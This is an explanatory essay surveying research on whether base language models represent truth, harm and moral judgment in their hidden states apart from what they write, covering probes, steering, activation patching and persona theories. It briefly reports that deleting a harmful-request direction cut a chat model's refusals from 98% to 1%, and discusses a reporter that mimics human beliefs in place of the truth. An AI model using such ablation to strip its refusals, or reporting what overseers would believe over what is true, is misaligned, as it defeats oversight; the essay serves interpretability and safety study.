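# Whether base language models represent good, harm and truth separately from what they write

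## Base models, hidden states and the tools for reading them

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict text. Its developers feed it web pages, books, code and other writing, and adjust it until it gives high probability to the text that comes next. Nothing in that task rewards kindness or honesty, and a base model will continue a racist pamphlet as readily as a sermon. Researchers disagree about whether such a model still represents internally that the pamphlet is cruel or that its claims are false. They also disagree about whether any such information is good enough to train other models with.

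Given the opening of a scam email, such as "Dear customer, we have noticed unusual activity on your account. To avoid suspension, please confirm your", a base model will typically continue with a request for a card number and perhaps a deadline. The result is fluent, false and an attempt at theft. The email doesn't show whether anything inside the model represents it as wrong, because a model could have written it with no concept of fraud or with a very good one.

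We can look for representations of good, harm and truth in a model's hidden states. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through several dozen layers. After each layer, it has a vector, or long list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the hidden states. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that the state at one token can draw on the states at earlier tokens but not later ones, and that the model computes its next word from the last token's state after the final layer. When the model chooses the word after "please confirm your", it can use information from earlier in the email only if that information has reached this last state.

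For each token in the training text, the model outputs a probability p for the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce −log p, summed over the whole text. The hidden states may therefore reflect any property of a passage that helps predict the next token, such as its language, its tone, or whether the writer is a bank or a thief.

Developers make the chatbots that most people use by post-training a base model. The model is first trained to imitate example dialogues, then to produce answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* gives the prompt "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" to the base and post-trained versions of Ministral-3-8B. The base version treats the prompt as text to continue, while the post-trained version treats it as a request for advice.

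### Reading and changing hidden states

The simplest way to look for a property in hidden states is to compare averages. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this for truth. They gave a model true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and false ones, recorded the hidden state h at the last token of each prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

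d = (mean of h over true statements) − (mean of h over false statements)

The result is a vector, called a direction, along which true and false statements tend to differ. For the email, one would subtract the average hidden state for fraudulent emails from the average for honest ones.

A linear probe turns a direction into a classifier. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w · h multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Usually a researcher fits w and b to labelled examples; Du and colleagues simply used d as w and left out b. They built the probe from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. On the base model Llama-3.1-8B it classified 81% of statements about cities correctly, 97% of Spanish–English translations and 77% of a mixed set of facts. A probe for fraud would read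 the scam email's hidden state and return, say, a 95% chance of fraud, although a good score alone doesn't establish that the model itself uses the information.

Steering tests for use, by changing the hidden state and watching the output:

h′ = h + λd

λ sets the strength and sign of the change. Adding the truth direction while the model assesses "The city of Seattle is in France" moves its answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means full confidence in the opposite answer, Du and colleagues measured an effect of 0.83 for cities in the base model and 0.61 for the mixed facts. A researcher can also delete a direction by subtracting from h the part that lies along it.

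Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Du and colleagues ran a model on "The city of Paris is in France" and saved its hidden states. They then ran it on the Seattle sentence and replaced a single state, at one token and one layer, with the saved one. If the answer changes to "TRUE", it depends on information at that location. The influential locations were the city, the country and the last token. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, patched the output of one attention head, which is smaller than a hidden state and brings in information from earlier tokens. They copied it from a run on "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" into a run on the same phrase with "Mocking" in place of "Comforting", and measured how far the prediction for the next word shifted from words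 like "wrong" towards words like "right".

These methods work on both chat models and base models, so it is easy to find something in a chat model and attribute it to the underlying base model. Du and colleagues tested when that is safe by transferring directions between the two. It was mostly safe for truth, since the base model's truth direction steered the post-trained Llama about as well as that model's own, with an effect of 0.90 on cities compared with 0.88. For harmful requests, the two models' directions had very different effects. Deleting the post-trained model's own direction for distinguishing harmful from harmless requests cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while deleting the base model's version left refusals at 95%. A finding about how a chat model handles harmful requests may therefore be a finding about its post-training.

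Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any internal state that affects the output. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) sets four stricter conditions for saying that a hidden state represents a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable reliable behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink at the printing works, but represents only the streets because its owner steers only by them. A probe provides evidence only for the first condition. Testing the others requires interventions such as steering and patching.

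On Yetman's account, a system can have a representation without using it successfully, just as someone who always holds a map the wrong way round gets lost but still has a map. Laubrock found something close to this in language models. When six base models and their post-trained versions had to tell whether a German text came from a human or an AI, probes on the hidden states separated the two kinds of text well. The models' answers did not, and they often ranked human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts.

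### What it means to judge something wrong

If a probe picks out the scam email, saying that the model judges the email to be wrong could mean several things, some of them much stronger claims than others.

The weakest is that the model represents the fact that people call this sort of thing wrong. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare noticed that people often use moral words in this way, and called it the "inverted commas" use. An office worker who says that a colleague went to a "good" school may only mean that other people rate the school highly. Hare's example, which Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993) discusses in *Logic, Fact and Representation*, is the remark "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos", from a speaker who means only that accepted standards require the visit. Rønnow-Rasmussen reads the speaker as asserting something about a standard, not telling anyone to do anything. A model could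 represent that people would call the email wrong, much as it represents that the email is in English.

A stronger claim is that the model classifies the email as wrong by some standard that does not depend on anyone's opinion. The two claims make different predictions about a story set in a town where everyone approves of cheating tourists. A model that tracks opinion should represent the cheating as approved of, while a model that classifies by such a standard should still group it with theft and fraud. In practice the two are harder to separate, because the model learned whatever standard it has from what people wrote.

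A still stronger claim is that the classification guides what the model does. Bromwich (2013), in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, discusses the philosopher Richard Joyce's example of a character whose moral classifications no longer guide her in the usual way. A group of libertines corrupts Eugenie, a well-brought-up young woman. Afterwards she applies moral words exactly as before, calling charity "good" and licentiousness "wicked", but she is now repelled by what she calls good and attracted to what she calls wicked.

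Philosophers dispute whether Eugenie still makes moral judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being moved, at least a little, to do it. Externalists hold that people can make such judgments without being moved, because the motivation has to come from a separate desire. Hare took the internalist side and counted the judgments of people like Eugenie as moral judgments only in inverted commas. Bromwich also defends internalism, arguing that applying a word to the right things isn't enough to understand it. A person who believed that sofas were religious artefacts, and not for sitting on, could still point to every sofa in the room. If internalists are right, a base model that identifies every fraud correctly but writes the scam anyway has made no moral judgment,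 whereas externalists can say that it may have made one without being motivated by it. Either way, an experiment can measure separately whether the model sorts cases correctly and whether that sorting guides what it writes, which is a good reason to report the two results separately.

A base model's only behaviour is producing the next word, so a representation can influence what it writes without guiding it morally. A representation of fraud, for example, may well make a scam email more effective by adding urgency and a more convincing imitation of a bank. Steering would detect that influence, but it would be a mistake to call it conscience. Moral guidance would require that representing a passage as wrong makes the model less likely to write it.

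### What it means to be separate from the output

"Separate" is also ambiguous. It often means that a researcher can read a property from the hidden states when the output does not show it. Laubrock reports a clear case with negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". Probes recovered whether these statements were true at or near the maximum possible score in every model, yet several base models gave answers that did not use this information. Laubrock distinguishes encoding, which puts information about the text into the hidden states, from readout, which turns those states into an answer. In those base models, only the readout failed, and post-training repaired it.

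A property can also be represented separately in the sense that changing its representation leaves the output unchanged. Researchers can test this by adding or deleting the relevant direction and checking whether the text stays the same. Adding and deleting can give different results. In the base Llama model, Du and colleagues deleted the direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and refusals of harmful requests barely changed, from 21% to 17%. When they added the same direction to harmless requests, refusals rose from 1% to 59%. Someone who had run only the deletion might have concluded that the direction had little to do with what the model writes.

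The claim can also be about location, meaning that one part of the model holds the property and a different part produces the answer. Laubrock tested this by swapping hidden states between versions of a model from before and after post-training. From the middle layers onward, the repair for negated statements was at the tokens after the statement, where the prompt's question appears, rather than at the statement itself. In earlier layers the statement's own states also contributed, strongly in one of the four models Laubrock traced, so the two parts are distinguishable but overlap.

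A model's representation of a property can be separate from its text in one of these ways but not in another. For example, a probe might detect fraud in the hidden states while the model writes an email that never hints at it, and shifting those states along the fraud direction might turn the email into an honest notice from a bank. Fraud would then be readable from the hidden states although the text conceals it, but its representation would still affect what the model writes.

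### Why truth belongs with good and harm

Truth is a standard for assertions, as moral standards are for acts. The scam email fails both, since it falsely reports unusual activity on the account. Truth is also where researchers have most thoroughly studied the gap between what a model represents and what it writes, partly because factual statements are easier to label than moral ones. Liga and colleagues had five annotators rate 242 pairs of phrases to make sure that the moral ones really were moral, and discarded 15 on which a second standard seemed to matter as much as the intended one. The statement that Seattle is in France can be labeled false without a panel. Relying on such easily settled facts limits what the truth results can show about morality, since a model might handle settled geography well and contested conduct badly.

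### Assistant text in base models

Many recent models are only roughly "base" models, in the sense of being untouched by post-training, because developers now commonly add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) study this stage in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. During midtraining the model still just predicts text, but the text is more specialised and often includes some written as instructions and responses.

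*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the training recipe for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model's midtraining mix contains about 100 billion tokens. About 1.1% of it comes from Tülu 3, a collection of example conversations made for post-training, and another 5% from Flan, a large set of tasks written as instructions. Roughly 8% more is worked reasoning, much of it from other AI models. The developers removed the special markers that normally separate the turns of a chat and joined the messages with blank lines. Their stated aim was to lay the groundwork for post-training. Du and colleagues used a Llama model fine-tuned on a Tülu 3 mixture as one of their post-trained models, so largely the same conversations count as base-model training in one project and post-training in the other.

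How much this matters for moral content is unclear. When Liu and colleagues mixed 5% of Flan into the training of small models (up to a billion parameters), it made almost no difference to how well the models later learned code, school mathematics or science questions. That is mildly reassuring, but those tasks have little to do with cruelty or fraud, where example conversations in which an assistant behaves well might matter more.

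By contrast, Microsoft (2026) used no text generated by language models in pretraining MAI-Thinking-1, and tried to remove AI-written pages from the material it collected. If a probe finds a representation of harm in the base version of a model like Olmo 3, the model may have learned it from predicting what humans write, or from more than a million documents of example conversations that developers had assembled to teach models how an assistant should behave.

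## The view that base models hold judgments their text does not show

The first of the three main views is that a base model may represent the scam email as a fraud even when it completes the email with a request for a card number. The argument is that training a model to predict text rewards it for tracking whatever influenced the text, including whether a claim is true or an act is cruel. The model then has that information even when its next word doesn't reveal it. On this view, developers who want a truthful or harmless assistant mostly have to bring out information the model already has.

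Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made the modern version of this argument in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wrote that "truth is a useful feature for many tasks", so training can lead a model to represent it. But training also leads the model to repeat common misconceptions, because people repeat them. They concluded that researchers should look for truth in a model's hidden states instead of relying on its answers.

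### The hidden causes of text

A writer's words depend on things they may never mention, such as how honest the writer is and what actually happened. Statisticians call these hidden causes latent variables. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) argue in *Features as Rewards* that a model that learns the patterns in its data has an incentive to represent the latent variables that produced them. In the scam email, a thief is the hidden cause of both the urgency and the request for a card number, so a model that infers the thief from the urgency can predict the request.

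*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why learning to predict text would give a model an incentive to represent truth. It starts from the premise that falsehoods tend to occur together. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. The paper uses simple artificial text in which each passage makes two factual claims, such as what the capital of France is and what nationality Churchill was. With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random.

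Suppose two models have memorised all the correct answers. The first ignores whether the opening fact was true. For the second fact, it can do no better than give the correct answer a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over the many wrong ones. The second model checks the opening fact and adjusts. In true passages it gives the correct answer a probability near 1, which reduces its loss by −log ρ. In false passages it stops spending probability on the correct answer, which reduces its loss by −log(1 − ρ). The average saving is

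H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

That comes to 1 bit per prediction if half the passages are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are true.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network on passages, only 1% of which were false. The network memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, but a direction separating true from false passages appeared in its hidden states only after about 7,500. At about the same time, the network became less confident of the correct answer after a false opening. When every passage was true, no such direction appeared. On this account, a model learns to represent truth because its training text contains falsehoods and those falsehoods tend to occur together.

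It is less certain whether false statements cluster enough in real text. In a collection of annotated articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place also adds a "false" event. A test on the pretrained model Llama-3-8B is more persuasive. When two false sentences came before a statement about which language someone speaks, the model assigned the correct answer less than a quarter of the probability it assigned after two true sentences. One would expect this result if the model had learned from its training text that false statements cluster.

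In these experiments, "true" means only the answer that appears most often with a subject in the training data. A misconception shared by most writers would therefore count as true.

The argument extends to morality, since moral properties also affect what people write next. Harry Law, in the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026), points out that an accusation calls for a response, while an excuse accepts a standard and tries to explain a departure from it. When a character in a novel betrays a friend, anger, guilt or an apology often follows, and a model that represents the betrayal can predict them.

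### Causes that the next word doesn't reveal

The second premise is that models represent a hidden cause even when it does not affect the very next word. After "We have noticed unusual activity on your", the next word is probably "account" whether a bank or a thief is writing, and the difference only shows several sentences later. Training counts errors over the whole text, so it can reward a hidden state for carrying information that only becomes useful later.

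EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that human writing contains many falsehoods, so a model that predicts it well will sometimes rate a false continuation as the most probable. This is another reason for the view, because a model may have to represent which claims are false in order to continue a hoax convincingly.

The small networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained suggest that a network can carry information forward but does not have to. Some networks with several layers encoded truth as soon as the first answer appeared, then copied it forward to where it was used. Others computed it only at the second subject, just before predicting the second answer. A probe applied to the first answer would have found the information only in the first group, although all of the networks used it.

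Burns and colleagues looked for a case in which a model's hidden states indicated different answers from the ones it gave. They placed wrongly answered questions before the real ones, hoping that models would imitate the errors. The accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of a probe fitted to its hidden states without labels rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The view predicts this pattern, but UnifiedQA isn't a base model, because it was further trained to answer questions. Most of the other models in the study resisted the misleading examples.

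### Eliciting a concept instead of teaching it

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, hold that pretrained models already have rich representations of mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, so post-training should not need to teach these concepts and can "just 'elicit' them". Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, trains a base model on labels that the model itself generates.

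Wen and colleagues accept that their method works only when a concept is salient, meaning that the model readily uses it to explain a set of labels without being told of it. When they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, although Llama certainly has some representation of the sun. The first two premises are therefore not enough to support the third, which requires that the model readily use the concepts of truth and harm when it judges examples, as well as represent them.

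Prasad and colleagues defend a version of this view that allows some labeled examples. They argue that if a model's hidden states already contain a feature, a very simple probe can learn to find it from relatively little data, and the probe's scores can then serve as a reward. They used such probes to train a model to make fewer false claims. This result is weak evidence about base models because they started from Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already post-trained, and used another AI system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label the probes' training examples.

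### Whether a useful cause becomes one clean variable

All three premises could be roughly right even if the model has no single representation of "false" or "wrong". A model could detect fraud from urgency and strange links, cruelty from insults, and falsehood from the style of a conspiracy website. These separate cues would predict text well, but a researcher who found the part of the model that responds to insults would learn nothing about how it represents embezzlement.

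*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), for example, describes a test of whether models that predict well have learned the principle behind their data. The researchers gave trained models a small amount of information about a new task and watched how they extrapolated. One law of gravity would have covered all the physics tasks, but the models behaved as if they were applying different, seemingly nonsensical laws to different tasks.

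*Alignment By Default* (John Wentworth, 2020) illustrates the problem with a perfect predictor, then offers a reply. A computer simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they did, so it must contain their values in some form, but nobody could locate them. Predictive power alone doesn't produce a simple representation of values, or even of ordinary objects such as trees.

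Yet image-processing networks often do have a single neuron or direction for trees. Wentworth argues that no real network has the capacity to track molecules, so it has to summarise. The best summaries keep whatever affects distant parts of the world and discard the rest. "Tree" is such a summary because the exact arrangement of a tree's cells makes no difference a mile away. Wentworth calls such concepts natural abstractions, and expects many different kinds of predictor to learn the same ones.

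Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values. In the comments, Wentworth was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that the values themselves are. Another commenter worried that a network might instead learn something that only correlates with human values in its training data, such as how much people smile.

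Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a mathematical reason to expect clean variables. They assume that hidden concepts c produce both the text so far, x, and the next token, y, so that

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

where the sum runs over every combination of concepts. The earlier text then affects the prediction only through p(c | x), the probability of each combination given that text. They prove that the final hidden state h of a perfect predictor is approximately

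h(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + b

with a fixed matrix A and vector b. If so, the hidden state depends linearly on the log-probabilities of the concepts, which helps to explain why linear probes work. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, had earlier analysed a model of the same general kind with yes-or-no concepts, and Prasad and colleagues cite it for their own argument.

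The approximation requires, among other conditions, that the text almost determines which concepts produced it, and a skilful scam is written to prevent that. A bigger problem is that the theorem assumes the concepts are among the causes of the text, so it can't establish whether "wrong" is one of those causes or a name that people give to several of them.

The case for a shared variable is stronger for truth than for morality. The truth probe that Du and colleagues built from five sets of statements also worked on a sixth, which separate representations for each set would not explain. Ravfogel and colleagues don't add to this evidence, because in their experiments with natural-language facts they trained each network on one type of fact. For morality, the best argument for a shared variable is that theft, cruelty and betrayal have similar effects on later text, such as blame, excuses and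 punishment. But each also has its own effects, and a model that represented them separately might predict the text just as well.

### The two essays called "Alignment by Default"

Wentworth and Law both write optimistically under the same title, but they make different claims. Wentworth's claim is about a concept that researchers could find inside a model. The claim depends on the structure of the world, so it should apply to networks trained on video as well as text. It also implies little about behaviour. Even if the concept is there, Wentworth gave only a 10–20% chance that later training would make a system pursue it, and about a 10% chance that the whole path would lead to an aligned system. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger commented that a system may have a concept in its model of the world without having it as an objective.

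Law's claim is about what a model tends to do, so it doesn't depend on finding a single variable inside the model. Law argues that learning to predict human text leaves a model with a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer, and how help and harm relate. Post-training then selects from the range of behaviour this produces. Law accepts that a base model can easily be led into toxic or dangerous text, but holds that without such steering its text already leans towards human norms.

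*Are base models aligned by default?* reports a small test of Law's claim on Qwen3 base models of five sizes. The experimenter wrote 28 scenarios, each ending with "I would choose to", and compared the probability of words like "refuse" with that of words like "help" and "write". When the scenario was a request for an email impersonating a bank, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, assigned refusing words 88% of the two groups' combined probability. That share was 93% when the prompt described the speaker as a moral person and 6% when it described an immoral one. Without either description, the average share across all scenarios rose from 4% in the smallest model to 76% in the largest.

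The trend is striking, but the scenarios typically begin "A user asks me", which is how people write about chatbots, so the models may have learned what chatbots say from text about them or by them. The two groups of words also made up only about a fifth of the probability that the experimenter recorded for the largest model. The change came at different model sizes for different scenarios. It appeared at 1.7 billion parameters for fabricated citations and at 8 billion for publishing someone's private details, and it never appeared for underage drinking. The experimenter interprets this as scenario-specific moral patterns rather than a single moral concept, which fits Law's claim well enough but not Wentworth's.

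Law considers the objection that being able to play both a saint and a villain does not make an actor a saint. Law replies that a model trained on the full range of human moral life has learned the structure that makes post-training work. In doing so, Law largely concedes the point about behaviour and relies instead on a claim about what the model represents, which is the claim that matters for hidden judgments.

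### What the view predicts

If prediction alone produces these representations, probes should find them fairly early in pretraining. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this for truth on saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, a base model. They gave the model series of factual statements and measured how well a probe could tell true contexts from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe could detect truth early in training, but only as the model learned the facts. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model could complete almost none of the facts and the probe scored 0.47. By step 20,000, the model completed 66% of them and the probe scored 0.75. At the end of training, the model completed 88% and the probe scored 0.83.

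The view also implies that a direction found in a base model should still work after post-training. Prasad and colleagues make a similar assumption when they apply a probe built on their starting model to the model they train from it. Du and colleagues' transfer experiments support this implication for truth but not for harmful requests, since deleting the base model's direction barely affected the chat model's refusals. A defender of the view can answer that post-training kept the representation of harm and created a new connection from it to refusal, but then has to show that the base model's direction still tracks harm in the chat model.

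Law proposes two observations that would count against the essay's version of this view. The first is that base models are no more inclined to behave like humans under some prompts than under others. The view would pass this test too easily, because even a model that had learned only superficial associations would respond to a prompt's wording. The second is that post-training could align a system that had never learned from anything human as readily as it aligns a language model. Testing this would be much more informative but far harder.

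The view's boldest prediction is that developers can train a model to judge truth or harm without labels. By comparison, the same method should fail for an arbitrary standard like the sun in the poems. If a base model needed as many labelled examples to learn "harmful" as to learn a rule someone had just made up, it would be hard to argue that post-training only elicits the concept.

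## The view that base models only predict what writers would say

The second main view is that a base model represents what people would say about the scam email, and that nothing in its training gives it a verdict of its own. A thief might call the email a good night's work, a victim would call it theft, and a fraud investigator would list the laws it broke. To predict all three, a model needs to represent who is writing and what that person thinks, but not which of them is right. Someone who holds this view can accept that probes find moral information in hidden states, since a model that predicts what writers say should represent their opinions.

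The third view is that the tools may not measure what they are meant to measure. A probe that separates fraudulent emails from honest ones may be responding to something that merely accompanies fraud, such as urgency. Its accuracy would then be little evidence of whether the model represents fraud, or anyone's opinion of it.

### Writers who disagree

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) illustrates the argument about characters with an imaginary encyclopedia. Each article has one author and consists of ten claims. A third of the authors believe one set of claims, A. Another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where the claims contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles and trained a small network to predict them, without labels showing who wrote each one.

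The network learned to write like individual authors. Of the articles it produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and the rest fitted only an author who believed everything. Halfway through an article, a linear probe could identify the author's type from the hidden state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state of A articles, it produced A claims 89% of the time.

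Suppose the A claims are true and the B claims are false. The network can't learn this from the articles, because the two camps are equally common and equally consistent, and the articles would look the same if B were true instead. For the same reason, the information wouldn't help it predict the text. Andreas concludes that when a model learns from people with incompatible beliefs, the beliefs it represents belong to the authors it is modelling, and we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any claim.

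Ravfogel and colleagues got a different result from their artificial text because its false answers were random. Once a network had detected a false passage, it could stop predicting the correct answer, so representing truth reduced its errors. In the encyclopedia, people on the same side make the same claims, so representing the side is enough to predict them. Real text contains both random mistakes and shared ones. Moral disagreement often resembles the encyclopedia. People who defended slavery, for example, held a connected set of opinions, which a model could learn to predict without representing that slavery was wrong.

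### Characters without an actor

The pseudonymous writer janus developed a broader version of this view in *Simulators* (2022), which compares a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws apply equally to a saint and a murderer. janus distinguishes the simulator, which is the model, from the simulacra, which are the characters it produces. Training rewards the simulator for realistic text, including realistic mistakes. janus therefore proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate characters with any goals, so a character's goals are not evidence of the model's own goals.

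Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply the idea to base models in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They hold that a base model has no beliefs or preferences, and that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" underneath its characters. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the model is asked to think of an object. If the player gives up and asks for the answer, the model names an object that fits its earlier replies. If the player then regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits, so it can't have settled on one at the start. By the same reasoning, a base model that answers "yes" when asked whether the scam email is wrong may not have held that view before the question.

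This argument is about behaviour and leaves much open about hidden states. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. They also accept that a simulator has at least the combined abilities of all its characters. A model that can convincingly play a fraud investigator must therefore have the information that an investigator uses to spot fraud. It remains unclear whether the model still represents the email as fraudulent when another character is speaking.

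The scam email is a poor test of this because the thief knows that the account is in no danger, so a model that tracks only the thief's beliefs will still represent the warning as false. The first two views differ more over sincere writers, such as someone who believes that the Earth is flat, or a slave trader who writes home that his business is respectable. If a base model represents only its characters' opinions, its hidden states should represent the trader's business as respectable, but they should also represent it as cruel if the model has its own judgment.

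### What is so and what a person would believe

Even if a model represents what is true, researchers may extract something else. In the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions. A thief could tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The system has to represent the tampering to predict that picture correctly.

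The developers now train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using examples that people labelled after watching the videos. One possible reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, looks up the diamond's location in the predictor's internal information and reports it. Another, the human simulator, infers what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Both reporters give the same answers wherever people label the videos correctly, so training on those examples doesn't favour either one. Where people make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

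A researcher who fits a probe to human labels of "wrong" has the same problem. The probe could find a representation of wrongness or a representation of what people call wrong, and the two would score equally well on any example that people judged correctly. The second is especially plausible for a base model, which learned to predict what people would say. Fitting the probe without labels doesn't solve this, because a character's opinions can be as consistent as the truth.

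Researchers can test the probe on factual questions that most people get wrong and check whether it matches the correct answer or the common one. This test is much harder to run for morality, because researchers would need cases that almost everyone misjudges and an independent way to establish the right answer. Past moral errors are the best substitute, although the model's training data also includes later writers condemning them.

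### Testing whether representations follow the character

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes an experiment on Gemma-3-27B, mostly in its post-trained version. The researcher repeatedly offered the model two tasks and recorded which one it started. After about 15 comparisons per task, covering 10,000 tasks, the researcher gave each task a score μ, chosen so that

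P(model picks task A over task B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ converts the difference in scores into a probability. The model liked mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests. The researcher then fitted a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's hidden states as it read each task alone. On topics left out of the probe's training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the real scores, where 1 would be perfect.

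Instructions such as "You hate cheese" changed both the model's choices of tasks and the probe's scores. For tasks on the topics the instructions named, the correlation between the changes in choices and the changes in scores was 0.95. It was 0.86 when the tasks mixed a subject with a different kind of work, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. The probe also worked reasonably well when the model played a practical Midwesterner (0.74) or an aesthete who found mathematics repulsive (0.73). These results support the view that models represent what a character values, because a fixed ranking of tasks would not have changed with the role.

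The probe did worse on a villain (0.38) and failed on a sadist (−0.16), whose favourite tasks were harmful requests. A probe for "whatever this character wants" should have worked on the sadist too. A probe fitted to the villain's choices predicted the sadist's at 0.68, so the hidden states did contain the sadist's preferences, which the original probe missed. The model seems to use some of the same machinery for different characters' preferences, but no single direction that works for all of them.

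Steering gave only modest evidence that the model uses this direction. In 300 pairs of tasks where the model had no clear preference before steering, the researcher added the direction at one task and subtracted it at the other. This shifted the model's choices by about 17%, while a random direction had almost no effect.

The implications for base models are less clear. A probe on the hidden states of base Gemma predicted the post-trained model's preferences on unfamiliar topics at 0.63, well above the 0.35 from a separate model that only summarised each task's text. The researcher suggests two explanations. The base model may represent what its current character values, and post-training then reuses that representation for the assistant. Or it may represent descriptive facts, such as that a task is dangerous, which correlate with the assistant's preferences. The role-playing tests could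 have helped decide between these explanations, but they used the post-trained model.

A model's representation of what is factual can also change with the character it is playing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the post-trained Gemma-3-27B that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers, the separation reversed, so that false answers were represented as factual. The same happened with a direction for ethical answers. The researchers suspected that both directions had only been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give.

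They therefore fitted a new factual direction that worked on both ordinary days and opposite days. During later role-plays, it still classified basic science correctly but reversed on the role-play's subject. In a scripted argument between two AI systems over whether they were conscious, the answers that looked factual changed each time the speaker changed. These answers changed much less after the model told a science-fiction story without playing a part in it. The reversals support the argument about characters, but the stable science results suggest that some information doesn't depend on who is speaking. The ethics reversal came from the original kind of direction, so it may reflect expected answers more than morality.

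*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) directly compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the base model it was made from. Each model was given a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, and had to predict how the coin landed. In one example, heads meant a question about dice and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the base model typically stayed near 50%.

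This fits the claim that a base model has no preferences of its own, and Anthropic's shorter account, the *persona selection model*, describes the assistant before post-training as "pure roleplay". But real coins land evenly, so 50% is the right prediction. The base model could represent that poisoning a city is terrible and still predict 50%.

### The default character in Qwen3

*Are base models aligned by default?*, the small Qwen3 study built over a weekend, tested only base models and offers evidence for both sides. It compared the share of refusing words after "As a moral person, I would choose to" with the share after "As an immoral person, I would choose to". Averaged over the 28 scenarios, the gap grew from 0.04 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.81 in the 14-billion-parameter model. The gap was nearly as large with "virtuous" and "wicked" (0.77) or "good" and "evil" (0.76).

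The widening gap supports the argument about characters. Larger models became better at writing both what a moral person would do and what an immoral person would do. A model that had learned in detail how people use the word "moral" could do this without making any moral judgment of its own.

The results from prompts that didn't describe the speaker's morals give the first view more support. The author measured how far these default answers were from the immoral person's answers, then subtracted how far they were from the moral person's, so a positive number means the default was closer to the moral person. The result was −0.25 at 1.7 billion parameters, +0.16 at 4 billion and +0.61 at 14 billion. Between the smallest and largest of these models, the probability of refusing words also rose from 5% to 12%, while the probability of complying words fell from 11% to 4%.

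Still, the default speaker is also a character. If most people who write about such requests would refuse them, a good predictor should refuse when it has no other information about the writer. The default also varied by request. Asked for a fake news article about a politician, the largest model gave refusing words 43% of the two groups' probability by default and 73% when answering as a moral person. So the shift towards moral answers is decent evidence about the writer these models predict by default, at least in 28 informal scenarios, but it doesn't establish that they represent a verdict separate from that writer's.

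### When a probe finds something else

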